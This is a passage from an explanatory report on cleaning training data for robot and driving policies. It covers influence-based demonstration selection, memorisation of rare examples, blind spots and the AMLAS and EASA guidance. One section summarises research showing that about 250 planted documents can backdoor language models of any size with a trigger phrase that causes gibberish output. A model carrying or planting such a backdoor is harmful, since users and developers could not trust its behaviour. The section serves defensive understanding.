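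The influence of z on f is the rate at which f changes as z gets more weight. With n records, removing z changes f by about −1/n times the influence.

The influence estimate can be checked by hand on the earlier braking example, which has 98 gentle stops at 1 and two hard stops at 9. The only adjustable value is the predicted braking, 1.16. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for a hard stop is 1.16 − 9, or −7.84, so the influence of a hard stop on the predicted braking is 7.84. Removing one of the 100 records should change the prediction by about a hundredth of its influence, so removing a hard stop should lower it by 0.078, to 1.082. The exact prediction after removal is the mean of the other 99 records, 1.081.

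The estimate is less reliable for a large network. According to *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing simulated demonstrations, the estimate describes only small changes around the trained policy and requires a smooth loss and an invertible Hessian. Deep networks often violate these conditions, so researchers use approximations and check them by retraining.

### CUPID step by step

In *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), the quantity to predict is the policy's success when it controls the robot. The method has five steps:

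1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot, and give each run a return R of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For every training step and every step of every run, estimate how giving the training step more weight would change the probability of the action that the policy took in the run.
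4. Combine these influences into a score for each demonstration, reversing their sign for failed runs.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train a new policy on the rest.

For a demonstration ξ and m runs τ, the score is

score(ξ) = (1/m) Σ_τ (R(τ)/T) Σ_(s′,a′)∈τ Σ_(s,a)∈ξ I((s′,a′), (s,a))

where I((s′,a′), (s,a)) = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s,a). The pair (s,a) is a situation and action from the demonstration, (s′,a′) is a pair from a run, and T is the number of steps, which the formula assumes is the same for all recordings.

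A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and a low score if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. The calculation doesn't require a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, because a standard result in reinforcement learning expresses a demonstration's effect on success using only the action probabilities.

Agia and colleagues used diffusion policies, which start with a random action and gradually remove the noise. The exact probability of an action under these policies is hard to compute, so they replaced it with the squared size of the noise that the network predicts. The training loss, a more obvious substitute, worked poorly.

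### Results on real robots

In the clearest test of unusual data, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The operator slid the bin into place in 80 demonstrations, and in 40 first lifted it and set it down in front of the shelf. For the test, the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable and did not show on camera. A policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. Training on data chosen with CUPID gave a success rate of 84 to 88 per cent.

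DemInf and a modified version of CUPID both wrongly gave the lifting demonstrations low ratings because those demonstrations varied more, and the resulting policies kept sliding the bin. DemInf is an existing quality measure that favours varied situations and predictable actions, while the modified CUPID added a penalty for erratic influence scores. Any method that favours the majority, such as median-of-means behaviour cloning, risks the same mistake.

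In another task, the robot had to take a book from a shelf. It could pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top, but otherwise had to pull it out vertically. Of the 80 demonstrations with a white background, 60 showed the horizontal pull, while all 40 with a dark background showed the vertical one. The policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, even with another book on top, and succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44 per cent). After CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, mainly horizontal pulls in front of white, success rose to 21 of 25 (84 per cent). The improvement is probably real, but with so few attempts its size is uncertain.

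Quality measures helped when the demonstrations differed mainly in skill. On a rope-tying task with 160 demonstrations of varying skill, CUPID improved the original success rate by 38 per cent on average, and adding the quality penalty improved it further. CUPID with the penalty also produced the best policies on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with 300 demonstrations per task. On a difficult two-armed task, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations beat a much larger published policy trained on all of them. But on the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

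Agia and colleagues report that intuitive measures of quality sometimes did worse than choosing demonstrations at random. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, found weak support for this with a much larger policy. They used 720 demonstrations of six real tasks and tested each policy 150 times. Training on two thirds of the demonstrations gave a success rate of 47.3 per cent when they chose by quality labels, 50.0 per cent when they chose at random and 68.0 per cent when they chose by influence scores. Training on all of them gave 60.0 per cent.

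Quality labels and random choice differ by four successes, which could easily be chance. Influence scores' lead over random choice is much more convincing than their eight-point lead over using all the data.

### Quality over Quantity

A second influence-based method compares demonstrations with a small validation set of good examples. For each training step, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, compute the gradient g of the recorded action's log-probability, scale it to length 1, and compare it with the gradient of every step in the validation set V:

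score(s, a) = the largest value of g(s′, a′)ᵀ g(s, a) for any (s′, a′) in V

The value is 1 if training on either step would push the policy in the same direction, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. The formula leaves out the Hessian to save computation. A demonstration's score is the average value over its steps, and the engineers keep a chosen number of the highest-scoring demonstrations.

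CUPID sums over all the steps of its test runs, so a training step that is relevant to only one of them gets a low score. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 steps, and only one shows the arm stopping for a person's hand. A training step with a similarity of 0.9 to that one and 0 to the rest has a maximum of 0.9 but an average of 0.0009. Using the maximum gives this rare match a high score, but it also gives a high score to any step that resembles one good example, even if that step would make the policy worse in every other situation.

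Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated task, placing a can in a bin, with 100 successful demonstrations, 100 failures and 10 validation examples. Successful demonstrations supplied 99.4 per cent of the training steps the method kept. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 76.0 per cent for the best rival method. On a real robot that learned to grasp a banana from 60 successes and 40 failures, the success rates were 86.7 and 56.7 per cent respectively.

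In both tests, the researchers helped the method by keeping as many demonstrations as there were successes, a number that engineers may not know. In the can task, they also cut the reaching movement from the validation examples because it looked the same in successes and failures. An engineer could find failures in this task more simply by checking whether the can was in the bin.

A harder test used demonstrations with no labelled failures. From 80 demonstrations with a peach, a mango, a snack and gum, the method selected the half most useful for moving a banana, and a policy trained on that half succeeded in 93.3 per cent of attempts. The policy's own runs can also replace the validation set. In a cabinet-opening task with 5 successful and 15 failed runs, Lee and colleagues subtracted the scores computed from the failed runs, and training on the selected data again produced a better policy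 than training on all the data.

An outside test of the method found no clear benefit. In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it to choose demonstrations of other tasks to add to a few examples of a new one. Average success was slightly lower than with a random choice in three of five settings and higher in the other two, but no difference clearly exceeded the variation between training runs. Finding related tasks is a different problem from removing bad demonstrations, so this doesn't contradict the original results, but it shows that they may not carry over.

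PICKER scores a demonstration by whether a pretrained policy makes errors in the same direction on it as on the new task. It had the highest average success in four of five settings, but this result comes from the group that designed PICKER.

### Ranking by movement alone

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, rank demonstrations without training a policy at all. They use a Fourier transform to split the position of the robot's hand over time into slow and fast oscillations, then add up the power of all of them:

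W = Σ_d Σ_Ω |X_d(Ω)|²

Here X_d(Ω) is the strength of the oscillation with frequency Ω along d, one of the three spatial dimensions. Demonstrations with a low W rank highest, on the reasoning that jerky corrections add fast oscillations. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts after each method removed half of the demonstrations.

| Operators and task | All data | Human quality labels | CUPID | Lowest W |
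|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skill, can | 91 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Mixed skill, nut | 87 | 85 | 77 | 90 |
| Novices, can | 31 | 71 | 21 | 86 |
| Novices, nut | 44 | 73 | 27 | 79 |
| Mean of eight settings | 58 | 72 | 53 | 74 |

The eight settings include the same four tasks with camera images as input. CUPID did poorly on the mixed-skill nut task, which fits Agia and colleagues' finding that nearly every demonstration there was useful. Its failure on the novices' data is harder to explain and shows that influence scores don't reliably beat simple measures.

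The new measure may work for a different reason than the one given. Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, implies that the sum of |X|² over all frequencies equals the number of time steps times the sum of the squared positions. The formula as printed therefore gives fast oscillations no special weight. It depends on how long the demonstration lasts and how far the hand is from the coordinate origin.

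A perfectly smooth demonstration at half the speed would score about four times as high. Clumsy operators also take longer. In Belkhale and colleagues' data, the worst group needed more than twice as many steps as the proficient one. Comparing the score with a ranking by duration alone would show whether the Fourier transform adds anything.

Sojib and colleagues also tested the measure with five older adults, who each gave a robot 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. Using it to remove 40 per cent of the demonstrations raised the fine-tuned policy's average success rate from 15 to 38 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for DemInf. For one participant, however, the success rate was 35 per cent with DemInf and only 15 per cent with the new measure.

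The paper acknowledges that a smooth but unsuccessful demonstration can pass the filter, but argues that most of the harm in novices' data comes from erratic trial and error. That seems right for the tasks it studies, but in the recycling-bin task the smoother, one-step demonstrations were the ones that led to failure.

### Demonstrations that matter only in an emergency

Influence scores depend on which situations the test runs or validation examples include. Suppose 2 of 120 demonstrations show the arm stopping because a person's hand has entered its workspace. If no test run includes a hand, these two demonstrations will have little effect on the actions in those runs, so their scores will be close to zero. If a hand appears in one of every 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one run includes a hand is 2.5 per cent for 25 runs and 9.5 per cent for 100.

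Engineers remove demonstrations with scores near zero only if they remove enough data. Suppose 30 demonstrations have clearly negative scores, 20 are close to zero, including the emergency stops, and 70 are clearly positive. Removing the 30 lowest-scoring demonstrations keeps the emergency stops, but removing the lowest 60 deletes them. CUPID gives no rule for choosing this number, which Agia and colleagues list as an open problem. Lee and colleagues recommend trying several, but this won't reveal that the emergency stops are gone if none of the tests contains an emergency.

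Demonstrations of emergency stops can even get negative scores. If the arm stops for a harmless shadow and the run fails, the demonstrations that taught it to stop lose points. Only a run in which stopping was right could offset that loss.

The recycling-bin experiment suggests that engineers can address this problem by staging emergencies in their test runs, as long as they also include enough ordinary runs to penalise needless stops. CUPID scored the lifting demonstrations higher because the researchers tested the policy with a bin that was hard to slide. With the original bin, sliding might have succeeded, and lifting would then have had no advantage in the scores.

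Balancing the scores across tasks gives only partial protection. Xu and colleagues found that a single ranking can favour tasks with strong gradients, so they rank each demonstration twice, once for its own task and once for all the others. They scale both ranks to between 0 and 1 and multiply them. A demonstration that is excellent for its own task but of little use elsewhere might get 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095, while one that is mediocre on both gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An emergency stop is likely to be of little use for other tasks, so reserving a fixed number of places in the dataset for emergencies would be safer.

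### Interactions and cost

Both methods score each demonstration separately, although its value depends on which others remain in the dataset. If three demonstrations show the same recovery, removing any one of them does little harm, so all three may get low scores and be removed.

The braking example shows how large the error can be. With 50 gentle stops at 1 and 50 hard stops at 9, the mean is 5 and each hard stop has an influence of 4, so removing one of the 100 stops should lower the mean by about 0.04. Adding up the estimates for all 50 hard stops predicts that removing them would lower the mean to 3, but it would fall to 1. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring interactions can limit the benefit when the selected set is large, and they suggest that future methods consider the diversity of the whole set. Removing a few demonstrations at a time and recalculating the scores would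 also help, but it would multiply the computation required.

Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy, according to Agia and colleagues. Sojib and colleagues measured running times of about 360 minutes for CUPID and 10 seconds for their own ranking. Xu and colleagues reduced the computation needed to estimate influence by compressing the gradients and approximating the Hessian. For a policy with billions of parameters, their method took 25.7 GPU-hours, compared with 8,054.6 for the standard calculation.

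Engineers can also use a smaller policy to select data for a larger one. Agia and colleagues selected demonstrations using small diffusion policies, and training on them improved π0, a large pretrained robot model, on both tasks they tried. But the smaller policy still has to attempt the task, and Sojib and colleagues warn that this can be risky on a real robot when the training data is poor. Engineers who want to run these attempts with a human hand in the workspace would need a simulator or a dummy hand.

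## When does removing unusual data make a policy less safe?

Deleting the few records of an emergency can leave a policy unable to handle it, even though its score in ordinary tests stays the same. NASA's software flagged and kept the satellite readings that showed the Antarctic ozone hole, although people often illustrate this danger by saying that it deleted them because they looked like errors. The delay in announcing the hole had other causes as well.

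### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in 1978, measured ozone from ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scattered back into space. Ozone is measured in Dobson units, and 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked on the data processing at NASA, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software relied on 21 standard ozone profiles with totals between 200 and 650 units. It could not reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged them. Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, puts the cutoff at 180 units.

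Many readings over Antarctica fell below the cutoff in October 1983, but NASA was about nine months behind in processing data and didn't reach them until June 1984. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours. They first suspected the ageing satellite, ruled that out, and looked for measurements from the ground. The published values from the South Pole station looked normal and were about twice as high as the satellite's, but they were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake. The station's next set of data, from October 1984, agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August.

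The British Antarctic Survey published first, in May 1985, when Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported a large fall in spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay. Shanklin had asked NASA in October 1983 whether satellites could confirm the low values, but his letter went to a centre that did not run the ozone instruments.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the December 1984 conference summary supports their account. Farman was more critical. In an oral history interview, which a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he complained that NASA had flagged something like 70 per cent of that October's data and told nobody, though he added that at least they had not deleted it. Because NASA had kept the readings, the team could reprocess them after extending the standard profiles below 200 units.

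A second measurement often exposes a fault, but here it delayed the right answer, because the faulty source gave the values that everyone expected.

The team might also have learned something from the locations of the rejected readings. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting failed readings from an earlier satellite in the winter of 1978. Readings could fail because their ozone value was below about 200 units, among other reasons, and the failures were mostly over the Antarctic. The senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour without explaining it. Kleespies sees it as an early sign of ozone loss, which is hard to confirm from a recollection. Engineers can still use the same method, plotting rejected braking records by place, weather and vehicle to see whether they cluster at one school crossing or in one car.

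In the ozone case, no machine acted on the measurements, so flagging the low readings delayed the discovery by months but did no more direct harm. A policy trained only on the unflagged readings would have had no examples below 180 units, but it would still have had to act when such a reading arrived.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

Suppose a company has 10,000 records of sudden stops. A few causes, such as a car pulling out, account for most of them. There are also 100 rare causes, such as a horse on the road or a mattress falling off a lorry, each responsible for 1 in 10,000 sudden stops. By chance, about 37 of these rare causes will appear exactly once, 26 more than once and 37 not at all. A filter that deletes every one-off record will delete the only example of each of about 37 causes, which together will produce about 37 of the next 10,000 sudden stops.

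Some one-off records are hardly worth learning from. If there are also 20,000 freak causes, each responsible for one sudden stop in ten million, about 20 of them will appear in the data. The chance that any of those 20 will recur in the next 10,000 stops is about 2 per cent. The company then has 57 one-off records, and nobody can tell from a single record whether its cause is rare or freak. If all the records are correct, keeping the 20 freak cases does little harm, while deleting all 57 leaves the policy without an example for 37 future emergencies.

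In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) turned this reasoning into a theory of classification. The theory treats data as a mixture of many groups whose frequencies the learner does not know, and assumes that the learner cannot predict well for a group until it has seen at least one member. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the model gives its recorded answer after training on the full dataset but would be unlikely to do so if that example were left out. When a large share of the data comes from groups that appear only once or twice, a learner must memorise single examples to reach the best achievable accuracy.

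Feldman gives a numerical illustration with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples. The second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on, so about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their group. A learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner's error rate would be about 15 per cent.

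The theory also covers wrong labels. The harm from ignoring a one-off example is proportional to a margin, which is how much more likely the recorded answer is to be right than any other answer. If the policy can only brake or carry on, and 90 per cent of one-off records are correct, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. With 60 per cent correct it is 0.2, and with 50 per cent it is zero, so fitting them brings no benefit. When a group has many examples, the policy can learn the right answer from the other records, and fitting a wrong one can do harm.

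*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far these theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. The theory also counts all mistakes equally, but a car failing to stop for a horse is much worse than most errors in labelling photographs.

### Deleting memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and gave each network a random 70 per cent of the training images, because leaving out each image in turn would have required millions of training runs. If 95 per cent of the networks trained on an image label it correctly, and 15 per cent of the other networks do, the image's memorisation score is 0.8. Comparing the same two groups on a test image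 measures how much the training image helps networks label that test image correctly.

They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2 per cent of the training set, and trained new networks. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 runs. The last row is calculated from the other two.

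| Test images | All training data (%) | After removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| The 888 affected | 72.1 | 45.4 |
| The other 9,112 | 76.4 | 76.3 |

Almost all of the damage falls on the 888 test images, partly because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on those images. The training and test images with the strongest links were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which would make memorising look more useful than it is. However, more than 80 per cent of the links were weaker than these.

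ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, offers a fairer comparison because images were selected for removal by memorisation score alone. Removing the 32 per cent of training images with a score of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than average ones. On handwritten digits, which vary far less, there were only 35 strong pairs.

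Images with high memorisation scores included both unusual examples and wrongly labelled ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, likewise concludes that useful rare examples cannot be told apart from useless or mislabelled ones by how strongly a model memorises them. Only the useful examples help the model with at least one new case, and engineers can discover this only if their test contains such a case.

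Later studies both support and limit the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them. If this holds for driving, memorising one record of a horse and another of a flooded road might help a policy handle a horse on a flooded road.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a case where memorising does harm. Suppose most drivers in the data brake when they see brake lights, and a few brake for an obstacle with no brake lights in view. A network can learn the brake-light rule for the majority and memorise the exceptions by an irrelevant detail, such as a billboard. It then fits every record, so training no longer pushes it to learn what an obstacle looks like. Keeping the exceptions is therefore not always enough, and the policy may need several examples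 of braking for an obstacle, with different backgrounds.

The memorisation score can miss memorised examples. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that two very similar examples that differ from everything else both get low scores even if the network memorises them, because each makes the other predictable. The study also found no direct link between reducing memorisation and improving performance on new data. All of this research used classifiers, so the nearest evidence for a policy is the recycling-bin experiment, in which a measure that favoured consistent demonstrations rejected the ones the robot needed.

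### How deletion creates a blind spot

In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) study situations that a policy cannot tell apart although they call for different actions. In their example, a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles treats an ambulance like any large white car, so it drives on instead of pulling over. They define an observation as a blind spot if the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces that observation.

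The ambulance example is an illustration, and the experiments used two simple games. In one, the policy moved a paddle to catch falling fruit. All the fruit was good during training, but in the test some fruit on the right was bad, and the policy lost 100 points if the paddle was directly beneath it. The policy received the fruit's position but not its type, so no amount of further training in the original game could have taught it to keep away from the bad fruit.

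Deleting data can produce the same behaviour for a different reason. Suppose a filter removes every drive in which the driver pulls over for an ambulance, because stopping at the roadside with a clear road ahead looks anomalous. The car's camera still captures ambulances, but nothing in the training data now teaches the policy to distinguish them from delivery vans. Engineers can fix this by restoring the drives, whereas in the fruit game they would have to add an input.

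The policy may give no warning of either problem. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that such mistakes occur where a policy is confident, so a rule that slows the car when the policy is uncertain would not help.

Their solution trains a second model to predict blind spots, using feedback from a person who can see the full situation. The policy asks for help when this model predicts one. The researchers compared several kinds of feedback, including corrections of the policy's own play and demonstrations by an expert. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, combining how many blind spots the model found with how often its warnings were right. In the fruit game, when only serious mistakes counted, the model scored 0.52 on new situations if trained on corrections and 0.27 if trained on demonstrations. An expert stays well away from bad fruit, so demonstrations rarely include dangerous positions.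 But the policy earned more points with the model trained on demonstrations, partly because it asked for help more often.

### Why a cleaned test set hides the damage

Filtering the test data can delete the situations in which a policy fails, and so hide the damage done by filtering the training data. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, removing the memorised training images lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on the full test set. If a filter had also deleted the 888 affected test images, the measured loss would have been about 0.2 points, which most engineers would accept in return for cleaner data.

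An untouched test set does not solve the problem if engineers look only at the average. Suppose 2 per cent of test drives include an emergency, and cleaning has these effects:

| Test drives | Failures before cleaning (%) | Failures after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Emergency | 10 | 50 |
| All | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The average improves slightly, but the car now fails in five times as many emergencies. Engineers should therefore report rare cases separately, and by type if they can, since good results for pedestrians could hide a failure with ambulances.

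Reporting rare cases separately also shows when a test contains too few of them. If a policy passes all 20 emergency drives in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 drives without a failure, the upper limit is about 1 per cent. Few companies will have recorded 300 ambulances at the same kind of junction, so most will have to stage or simulate some of these drives.

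An untouched test set keeps its label errors, which can hide the benefit of cleaning the training data. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts which apps Google will remove from its store. Three detectors agreed that 7,598 of 870,514 apps probably had wrong labels, but neither removing these apps nor reversing their labels improved the classifier. They were too small a share of the data to matter much, and removing them also discarded useful information. The test set also came from the same source and had the same kinds of error, so correct predictions for mislabeled apps would be scored as wrong.

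Engineers can keep the original test set and add a version in which they correct only confirmed errors. They should choose the records to check at random or by type of situation. If they check only the drives in which the new policy failed, they will find errors that made the policy look worse but miss those that made it look better.

### Planted records that look normal

Cleaning removes unusual records, so it gives little protection against planted records that look normal. It may make the policy less safe if it deletes records of real emergencies and leaves the planted ones in place.

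The number of records needed can be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

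Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the largest model, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. Success therefore depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models.

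This result is in tension with the long-tail argument. A network that can learn a rare response from a few genuine records can presumably learn a planted one the same way. Deleting more data is impractical. If planted documents look like all the others, a filter that removes the oddest 1 per cent of documents will catch two or three of the 250. Reducing the 250 to 100 would mean discarding about 60 per cent of the training set.

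Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more documents. They did not test whether the behaviours persist after the realistic further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, though further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect in their smaller experiments. They also studied only language models, so their figure of 250 documents is not a precise estimate for a self-driving car.

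Later studies examined related questions, though none of them is a direct replication:

- *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) held the share of planted text constant in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Its effect on raw models was roughly the same at all sizes. After training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest kept under 15 per cent.
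- *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size, which makes it less likely that one number holds everywhere.
- *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting planted fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen its effect. The kind of clean data mattered, and with only general instructions as the clean data, the planted behaviour did not appear.

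Tracking where records came from protects a policy better than checking how unusual they look. If a log links every drive to a vehicle and a supplier, engineers can limit how much data comes from any one source and remove everything from a source that turns out to be dishonest. They can also test the finished policy for unexpected behaviour, although a test is unlikely to include a trigger nobody knows about.

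### When keeping everything is more dangerous

Keeping every record can also lead to deaths. If a faulty sensor logs emergency stops on a clear motorway, a policy may learn to brake hard in front of a lorry. If a hospital records micrograms as milligrams, a treatment policy may learn a dose a thousand times too high. Keeping poor data also hurt performance in the robot experiments described earlier, where behaviour cloning failed badly on corrupted actions and removing half of the novices' demonstrations helped greatly.

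Deletion has even helped on CIFAR-100, one of the datasets that Feldman and Zhang used. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, tracked how strongly a network favoured each image's given label during training. They chose a cutoff for removal by deliberately mislabelling some images and observing how the network treated them. Removing 13 per cent of the CIFAR-100 training images reduced the error by 1.2 per cent. On WebVision50, a set of web photographs, removing 17 per cent reduced it by 1.6 percentage points.

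The two results on CIFAR-100 are compatible because the studies removed different kinds of images. Accuracy fell when Feldman and Zhang removed images that demonstrably helped the model classify new ones, and rose when Pleiss and colleagues removed images that behaved like known errors. The amount of data removed is therefore a poor guide to the harm done. Even when overall accuracy rises, accuracy on rare kinds of images could still fall, as in the table of test drives above.

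Methods for finding wrong labels tend to flag correct but unusual examples as well. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that a correct exception to a general rule can look like an error, and that a filter may reject good records because its model is too simple. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that detectors confuse examples from small classes with mislabelled ones. It helped to calibrate the network first, so that, for example, predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time.

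Feldman's theory suggests that deleting an unusual record is riskier when it comes from a rare situation. A record with no close neighbours may be the only example from which the policy can learn about that situation. Deleting a record that contradicts hundreds of others from the same situation does little harm, because the policy can still learn what to do from the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires records that include the relevant inputs, such as a camera image that shows a child in the road.

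Engineers should therefore use evidence about what caused an unusual record to decide whether to remove it, and a random sample can show how urgently they need that evidence for the rest. Suppose a company has camera footage of 400 one-off hard stops, and reviewers check 50 at random. If 45 are genuine emergencies, the true share is probably between 78 and 97 per cent, so the company should keep the unchecked records and correct the five errors. If only five are genuine, training on the other 350 would teach the policy mostly errors, but deleting them unseen would discard about 35 real emergencies. At two minutes a clip, someone could review all 350 in about 12 hours.

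If there is no footage, engineers can collect several labels for each rare example instead of dropping it, as *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) suggests. For a hard stop, several experienced drivers could independently judge what the right action would have been. If the drivers disagree, the engineers can train policies with and without the doubtful records and compare how often each policy brakes needlessly and how often it misses an emergency.

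## What do safety rules require of training data?

In some industries, engineers who clean training data have to justify the result to a regulator. The main documents for aircraft, cars and medical devices allow them to remove outliers, and none sets a minimum number or share of emergencies in the training data. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the data covers those conditions and, to varying degrees, record what they did to the data. Many of these documents are guidance or drafts, so few of the requirements are binding yet.

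### The York method

Researchers at the University of York wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) to help developers build a documented argument that a learned component is safe. Developers first write safety requirements for the component, then derive requirements for its data under four headings:

- Relevance is how closely the data matches the conditions of use. Training images for a car should come from about the height of its camera, which rules out aerial views.
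- Completeness is how much of the range of conditions the data covers, such as all times of day and all kinds of street lighting.
- Accuracy is how closely the records and labels match what happened.
- Balance is how the samples divide between situations or groups. A DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6 per cent of patients were men, although hospitals would use it for both sexes.

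The guidance illustrates completeness with a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of partial occlusion. That makes 16,856 combinations. Developers who check them systematically might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The data for most real systems cannot cover every combination, so developers have to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

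Developers also have to justify an imbalance in the data when some situations are naturally rare. AMLAS accepts that it is not practical to record young children crossing in front of fast cars, but developers still have to show, with other evidence, that the system controls the risk of such rare events.

Part of that evidence comes from a separate verification set, which should concentrate on difficult conditions the system could meet. The people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they keep its contents from the developers. Otherwise the developers could produce a model that passes one test, such as detecting a child in a red coat, but still misses other children.

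AMLAS has no separate rule for outliers. It treats "the removal of noise" as one step in preparing the data, and developers must log the decisions they make at each step. They can still log a decision made for a bad reason. In one of the guidance's examples, developers fill in missing blood pressures from patients' ages because the two are correlated in the data. In a sepsis dataset, this could assign an ordinary blood pressure to a patient who was collapsing and whose blood pressure nobody had time to measure.

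According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS covers components trained by offline supervised learning. This includes behaviour cloning but not offline reinforcement learning. Festor and colleagues nevertheless used AMLAS in their safety study of the AI Clinician, which was trained by offline reinforcement learning. For such systems, developers would also have to check the accuracy of the rewards and the recorded next situations.

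### When accuracy, completeness and balance conflict

Suppose a company has data on 10,000 braking events. In 9,900 of them, the driver braked gently. The other 100 look like hard stops, but only 60 were real emergencies and 40 were sensor faults. The table shows the results of five ways of treating these data.

| Treatment | Correct records (%) | Different real emergencies | Real emergencies' share of the data (%) |
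|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 99.6 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Delete every hard stop | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Show every hard stop 99 times | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| Check footage and delete the 40 faults | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Delete the faults, then show each emergency 165 times | 100 | 60 | 50 |

A rule that deletes every implausible stop makes the data accurate but also removes all the emergency stops. An AMLAS review would reveal that gap only if the company had listed emergency stops among the situations the data must cover. If the list contained only weather and time of day, the remaining 9,900 gentle stops could pass every check.

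Showing the hard stops more often, by contrast, gives equal numbers of gentle and hard stops, but it also multiplies the 40 faults until a fifth of the records are wrong. Checking the footage first avoids both problems.

AMLAS lets developers choose how the training data is distributed, and equal numbers are only one option. A policy trained on the last mix in the table could still brake needlessly, even though every record is correct.

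### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more direct advice on outliers. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA suggests "keeping or capping outliers, or sometimes removing them", depending on the effect on the developer's data quality requirements. Its list of data errors includes sensor errors, wrong labels, and errors that people or tools introduce through "removal of presupposed outliers". An example would be deleting the record of a real emergency stop because it looks like a fault.

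EASA also tells developers to detect and remove inliers, the statistical term for wrong values within the normal range. For outliers, it recommends only that developers define, detect and manage them. This distinction suits the braking data, which can include correct values that look wrong as well as errors that look ordinary.

Outliers can also squeeze ordinary values together when engineers rescale measurements. If engineers divide all braking values by the largest, and a faulty sensor has logged 900, a gentle stop of 1 becomes about 0.001 and an emergency stop of 9 becomes 0.01, so the network receives two nearly identical numbers. EASA notes that developers may rescale the data later, after they have dealt with the outliers.

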